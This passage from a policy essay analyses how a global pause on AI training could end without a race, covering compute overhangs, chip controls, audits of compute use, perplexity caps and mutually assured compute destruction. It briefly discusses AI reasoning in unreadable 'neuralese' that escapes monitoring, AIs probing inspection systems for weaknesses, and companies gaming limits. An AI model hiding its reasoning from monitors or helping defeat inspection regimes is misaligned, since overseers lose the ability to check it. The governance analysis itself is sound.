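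Scher and colleagues would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Their executive council would start with only the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent. It could later add other states with significant power or influence over AI development, but most countries would probably have no vote on the restart.

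The offer of access might be hardest to honour when training resumes, because companies would want to move chips from serving customers to training. Countries that depend on rented AI services could then face higher prices or lose some of those services. This is an inference, but it suggests that poorer countries should ask for guaranteed access after the restart as well as during the pause.

For enforcement purposes, Plan A would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this treats the host countries as useful locations instead of sovereign governments with their own interests. Two powers that chose a restart date for the whole world would invite the same objection, even if the date applied to everyone.

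Treaties sometimes give weaker countries more time or looser limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let developing countries that used little of them delay its controls by ten years. An AI agreement could similarly let countries with little compute resume training early. This might add little danger while those countries had few chips, but foreign companies would have a strong reason to build data centres there. The exemption would therefore have to depend on who controlled the chips as well as where they were.

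### Letting some restart first

In a staggered restart, a few developers could train the first new models while evaluators gave those models their full attention, and the rest could avoid the faults the evaluators found. But the first group would get ahead in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, developers make 18 months' worth of progress in about 11 months after a one-year pause and in about one month after a five-year pause. A three-month head start would cover roughly a quarter of that period in the first case and all of it in the second. After a long pause, then, any delay long enough to learn much might also be long enough to decide the race. The countries told to wait would resent it, as Japan resented its naval ratio, and might restart without permission. Governments could reduce the first group's lead by having it share its results with everybody, but the leading country would then have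 to give its rivals its most valuable methods. Carlsmith also worries that combining development in one international project would concentrate too much power.

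## What could keep a simultaneous restart from becoming a race?

After a long pause, letting some countries restart first could be enough to decide the race. Governments may therefore prefer a common restart date and look for other ways to slow development afterward. They can keep chips and methods from accumulating during the pause, limit how fast developers advance after it, and arrange to destroy the extra chips if the agreement fails.

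### Letting less build up

Plan S restricts both chips and research. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips. The coalition would gather these chips in monitored facilities and track new ones as factories produce them. Export controls would cover the chips and the inputs needed to make them. Inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with the ban on dangerous research.

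If the research ban worked and nobody built more chips, developers would restart with no better algorithms and no more compute than they had before the pause. But the outline tracks new chips without stopping their manufacture. If the number of chips kept tripling each year while algorithms stood still, developers would have 27 times as much compute after a three-year pause as they had at the start. To avoid an overhang, governments would have to limit chip production too.

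Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information during inspections. They also think it could help authoritarian governments, though less than the present course does.

Small secret projects could make the plan fail. Researchers developed the transformer on a single machine with eight chips, so inspectors could easily miss an important experiment. Hidden chips would also matter more than under Plan A. A secret stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage when the world has a huge number of chips, but it might be decisive if everyone else had stopped building them.

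### Growing hardware or growing software

Plan A lets hardware grow and holds software back, mainly so that developers have enough compute to use safer methods. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or monitoring programs can read it. A model might do as well with less compute if it reasoned in what researchers call neuralese, internal numbers that nobody can read. If every country had plenty of chips, they could all ban neuralese and use bigger models to reach the same performance. Plan A calls the extra compute this requires a safety tax.

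They also hold back software because algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. One co-author guesses that if companies published all their research, secret projects could use about 38 percent of the progress in capabilities. The strictest secrecy might cut this to 7 percent, but outsiders would then learn almost nothing about whether the models were safe.

Forethought suggests that governments instead ban new compute and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, rivals would race with roughly the chips they had at its start.

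Forethought acknowledges two big drawbacks to this. Developers might have to use neuralese sooner, when the models available to help make it safe are weaker. Better software would also leak. Companies could reduce the leaks with stronger security, or favour algorithms that work only at very large scale. They could also design frontier software and chips together, so that the software would run badly on a secret project's hardware.

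However, the safety tax creates its own overhang. If readable reasoning needs ten times as much compute as neuralese, a developer that switched to neuralese when the pause ended would gain as much as if it had ten times as many chips, on top of any real growth in its hardware. This assumes that somebody had already worked out how to make neuralese work.

More hardware also makes hidden chips harder to rule out. One of Plan A's authors estimates that a competent Chinese secret project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. If the world's compute grew a hundredfold and that percentage stayed the same, the hidden compute would equal half of the world's original total. To keep the hidden amount from growing, inspectors would have to account for an ever larger share of all chips.

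Even 0.5 percent of today's chips might be enough for a dangerous project. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, that is about 100,000 H100s, which at typical efficiency could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its recent models took no more than that many operations to train, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

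backslashN fears that this undermines the case for publishing algorithms, which assumes that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter replies that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more compute. The disclosure is awkward for a plan based on software growth too, since leaked software would be just as useful to a hidden cluster.

Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If readable reasoning turned out to be essential, governments could allow more chips, although building them would take a while. Governments that started with hardware would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories to reverse their choice. This argument seems persuasive for avoiding a race on the restart date, but it is less clear that it outweighs the safety benefits of readable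 reasoning, which nobody has measured.

### Restarting at the old pace

A company with a large stock of chips doesn't have to use them all for capability research. Gan shows how it could instead repeat the path it would have followed without a pause. Suppose its compute *K* grows at rate *G*, and it would have put a share *x*₀ into capability research. If it starts *τ* months late with the smaller share *x*₀*e*^(−*Gτ*), then

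*x*₀*e*^(−*Gτ*) × *K*(*τ* + *u*) = *x*₀*K*(*u*)

where *u* is the number of months since it started. The left side is the late company's research compute, and the right side is what it would have had at the same stage without the delay. Because the two are equal, its research goes equally fast and every milestone arrives exactly *τ* months late. Gan calls this the replay identity.

In the scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a company that restarts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. It can use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

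If the company spends the year before the restart on expanded safety research, with 55 percent of its compute, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. The 20 percent figure given earlier was for a similar pause that started six weeks later and ended with capability research back at its full share of compute. Gan does not report a result for the earlier start date with a full-share restart, but the same equations give about 20 percent for that case too. Almost all of the five-point difference therefore comes from the slower pace. The company takes 18 months instead of 11 to make the same progress, and it learns more about safety in that time.

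The company could reduce the risk further by putting all its compute into safety research before the restart, but its customers would get nothing during that time. The table shows what Gan's scenario implies for customers. The risks, like the scenario's other results, depend on a judgment about how productive safety research is.

| What the company does | Risk of catastrophe | Service value lost over two years | Service value lost over five years |
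|---|---|---|---|
| Never pauses | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Spends a year on safety research, then replays its old path with the usual 5 percent of compute on safety | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
| Spends a year on safety research, then replays its old path with all spare compute on safety | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| Spends 7.5 months on safety research, then replays its old path with 40 percent of compute on safety | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

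The five-year losses look small because the company returns to normal service after the 18 months of progress, when it has far more compute and much better models. A company that needs revenue to stay in business might not survive the first two years.

The replay identity also does not account for methods that researchers have saved up. If those methods make research twice as fast for the same compute, Gan's equation implies that the company must cut its research compute to a quarter to keep the old pace. After a one-year pause, its research share would fall from 12.5 to about 3 percent. Regulators would have to estimate the effect of the new methods before anyone had used them at full scale.

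A company that expects its rivals to race has no reason to hold back on its own. Gan's calculation assumes that the company follows the rule, so governments would need some way to check that it does.

### Checking how companies use their compute

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a proposal by Dean and Larsen that might help keep a simultaneous restart from becoming a race. Each company would record every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other uses, and publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of the projects it had classified as other uses. An outside auditor would check the figures.

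A limit on capability research would then move compute to other uses. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The limit would cost companies less than a halt because they could earn money with the chips they take away from research.

Dean and Larsen admit that the basic audit would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. A company could run research on somebody else's chips or label capability research as safety research. Its leaders might lie, or some of its staff might deceive the leaders. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

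That may be good enough after a short pause, but not after a long one. The figures in the table are for a company that can put another 6 percent of its compute into capability research without the auditor noticing. They are based on the scenario's growth in compute and Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research.

| Length of pause | Research share that keeps the old pace | Speed with another 6 percent | Speed at the old 50 percent share |
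|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5% | 1.2 × | 2 × |
| 2 years | 3.1% | 1.7 × | 4 × |
| 3 years | 0.8% | 2.9 × | 8 × |
| 5 years | 0.05% | 11 × | 32 × |

A fixed limit on the share of compute used for research, such as the 15 percent that Dean and Larsen suggest, has the same weakness. After a three-year pause, a company that obeyed it exactly could still do research about 4.4 times as fast as it would have without a pause. The limit would have to fall with each year of the pause, or governments would have to cap research compute at a fixed amount instead of a share.

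Dean and Larsen want governments to use the year their limit would gain to prepare something like Plan A or Plan S, and they do not present the limit itself as a lasting solution. But the audits could be useful for longer, because a company that can prove it is holding back gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

### Raising a ceiling gradually

Governments could also limit the size of each training run and raise the limit together, as Plan A does during its slowdown. They would need a way to adjust the limit as algorithms improved. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel regularly revise it, such as when a new model matches earlier ones on broad capability tests but needed less compute to train. They recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

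A panel like the one designed for a pause could also manage a restart. If algorithms had become 27 times as efficient during the pause, the panel would have to start by limiting training runs to 1/27 of the compute used in the largest earlier training run to hold capabilities where they were. It could then raise the limit in steps, waiting after each one to see how the new models behaved.

Chips and methods keep improving while the ceiling rises, which makes it harder for the ceiling to catch up. If both improve threefold a year before, during and after a three-year pause, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and on the restart date developers have 729 times as much as they may use. If the ceiling also rises ninefold a year, that gap never closes. The ceiling would have to rise 27-fold a year to close it in six years, or 81-fold a year to close it in three.

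Governments would therefore have to keep the ceiling indefinitely or accept faster progress than before the pause, unless growth in chips or methods slowed. If the number of chips grew only 1.25-fold a year after the restart, a ceiling that rose ninefold a year would release the whole stock in about seven and a half years, so limits on building chips could still be useful after training resumed.

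A ceiling can limit risk instead of compute. The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company to a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors. Developers would slow down whenever the risk got too high, however many chips they had. In Gan's scenario, a similar limit delays progress by a year if safety research is as productive as Gan infers. The delay grows to 25 months if the research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

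Countries might agree to a limit of 1 percent monthly risk of catastrophe when they expect a one-year delay, then abandon it if the delay reaches four years. They might also disagree about whether a model exceeds the limit, because nobody knows how to measure that risk.

### Limiting how well models predict text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure closely related to pretraining loss. A model with lower perplexity predicts text better. Developers would agree not to cross a shared limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific goal.

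A perplexity limit, unlike a limit on training compute, still constrains developers when a better algorithm lets them train a stronger model with the same number of operations. Governments could set the first limit at the perplexity of the best models from before the pause, then lower it in steps.

Pachocki acknowledges that such limits would miss advances made outside pretraining. Anthropic similarly worries that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter systems despite the limit.

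Companies could also manipulate the measure. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero. Auditors would catch anything that obvious, but they might have more trouble with a company that changed how it divides text into pieces, or trained its model to predict several pieces at once, since it could have legitimate reasons for either change.

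A perplexity limit would also create a new overhang. Companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods that they were not allowed to use, and anyone who broke the limit might quickly return to near the old trend. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way to slow AI has this problem. A company that has moved compute to its customers can move it back, and a company that has to wait before using a new model already has it finished.

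They still support the proposal, and would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research into pretraining methods. An overhang does harm overall only if the later speedup outweighs the time gained beforehand, and governments might lift the limit gradually or never. But a perplexity limit alone looks like a weak remedy for the overhang left by a long pause, because companies could still use all their accumulated chips for post-training.

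### Making the extra chips removable

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* accepts a large stock of chips during the pause and prepares to destroy it if the deal fails. Under the plan, countries deliberately enter a system of mutually assured compute destruction, in which each makes most of its AI hardware easy for its main rival to disable.

The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other could stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

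One of Plan A's authors says the sites should be close to the rival so that their owner cannot hold on to them. The United States could not defend data centres in Mongolia against China, for example, but its staff could wreck the chips before they left. If the data centres were farther from China, the two countries might fight over them, the United States might manage to keep them, or China might decide that destroying them was too much trouble.

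Each country would keep a protected reserve of compute about as large as its stock before the deal, so destroying the rest would return both countries to roughly the hardware they started with. The reserve could also hold chips that run only safe models, whose weights are built into the hardware. A country would lose less if it could still use AI for ordinary work.

In the three-year example with the fastest growth, destroying everything except the reserves would reduce the build-up in effective compute from about 3,400-fold to 27-fold. The remaining 27-fold increase comes from better algorithms, which nobody can destroy once companies have published them.

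### Would the threat work?

Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect a violation quickly and reliably enough. With so much compute, an intelligence explosion might be over within days. Even if it took longer, the violator could copy its model weights and new algorithms to a safe place before losing its data centres, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. It could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection system. Forethought suggests that countries should train all AIs to refuse such work, but the people who strengthen the inspection system would need some AIs to look for the same weaknesses.

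Destroying the chips could also take too long, because a violator might have disabled the shutdown mechanism in advance and could send troops to defend its data centres. Banning its military forces from the area around those data centres would help.

More countries would make the arrangement harder to manage. If Europe caught up with the frontier, it might put some data centres near the United States and some near China. The United States could then disable only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to disable the rest. Forethought worries that China and Europe could together start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

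But Forethought's greatest concern is that leaders wouldn't carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, a country holds back from attacking because its rival would retaliate. Similarly, China might hold back from destroying American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's. If China decided to race instead, both countries would keep their chips.

China would also gain little from carrying out the threat, because the American project would already be ahead and falling back on the reserves would restore the large American lead in compute. Leaders and their successors would have to keep believing for a decade that a fast intelligence explosion was too dangerous for anyone to attempt.

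Rivals responding to a violation might have to destroy much more than data centres, because a violator could soon replace its chips if it still had chip factories, and could soon replace the factories if it had billions of robots. Plan A therefore places factories and robots where the rival could destroy them too. By the time there are that many robots, they and the factories might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far more pressure against destroying an industry of this size.

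Plan A's reserves are a partial answer because they would limit what each country lost. The encrypted messages may also help, since a leader might find it easier to switch off a rival's chips for a week than to bomb them. But the rival would probably switch off that leader's chips in return, and neither measure gives a lagging country much reason to stop a race by destroying its own best hardware.

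Forethought's possible solution is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. A leader's hesitation could then no longer prevent enforcement, but a false alarm could cause a disaster that no person had chosen. Governments would also have to trust AI systems with the decision to bomb, after agreeing to slow down because they did not yet trust AI.

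### If the pause collapses without warning

If a pause collapses, the measures most likely to help are those that have already changed what developers have. If governments have kept chips from accumulating, no country can undo that in a week, since new data centres usually take a year or more to build and new chip factories take longer. A research ban also leaves developers with fewer methods on the first day, but they could start looking for more immediately, with AI systems to help them.

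Mutually assured compute destruction is meant for a pause that collapses. It would be of little use in ending a pause in an orderly way, because no government would destroy its chips on the day it became legal to train with them. Governments could keep the system after an orderly restart to deter anyone from breaking the new limits. If the pause collapsed, the system would work only if leaders acted within days, when they might not yet be sure who had broken the deal.

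Most limits on pace would work only if the pause ended in an orderly way. A rising ceiling, a limit on research compute or a perplexity limit depends on auditors keeping their access and governments still wanting the rules. National laws could outlast the treaty, but a government that thought its rivals were racing might soon repeal them. If companies already had a trusted system for reporting how they used their compute, rivals could at least use it to negotiate a new slowdown.

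Limits built into the chips themselves could stay in force after the inspectors left, until owners found a way around them. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe tamper-proof caps on how much training chips could do, and hardware that would shut down when a cluster became too large. But the technology is not ready, and governments would have to install it in most of the world's AI chips before the collapse.
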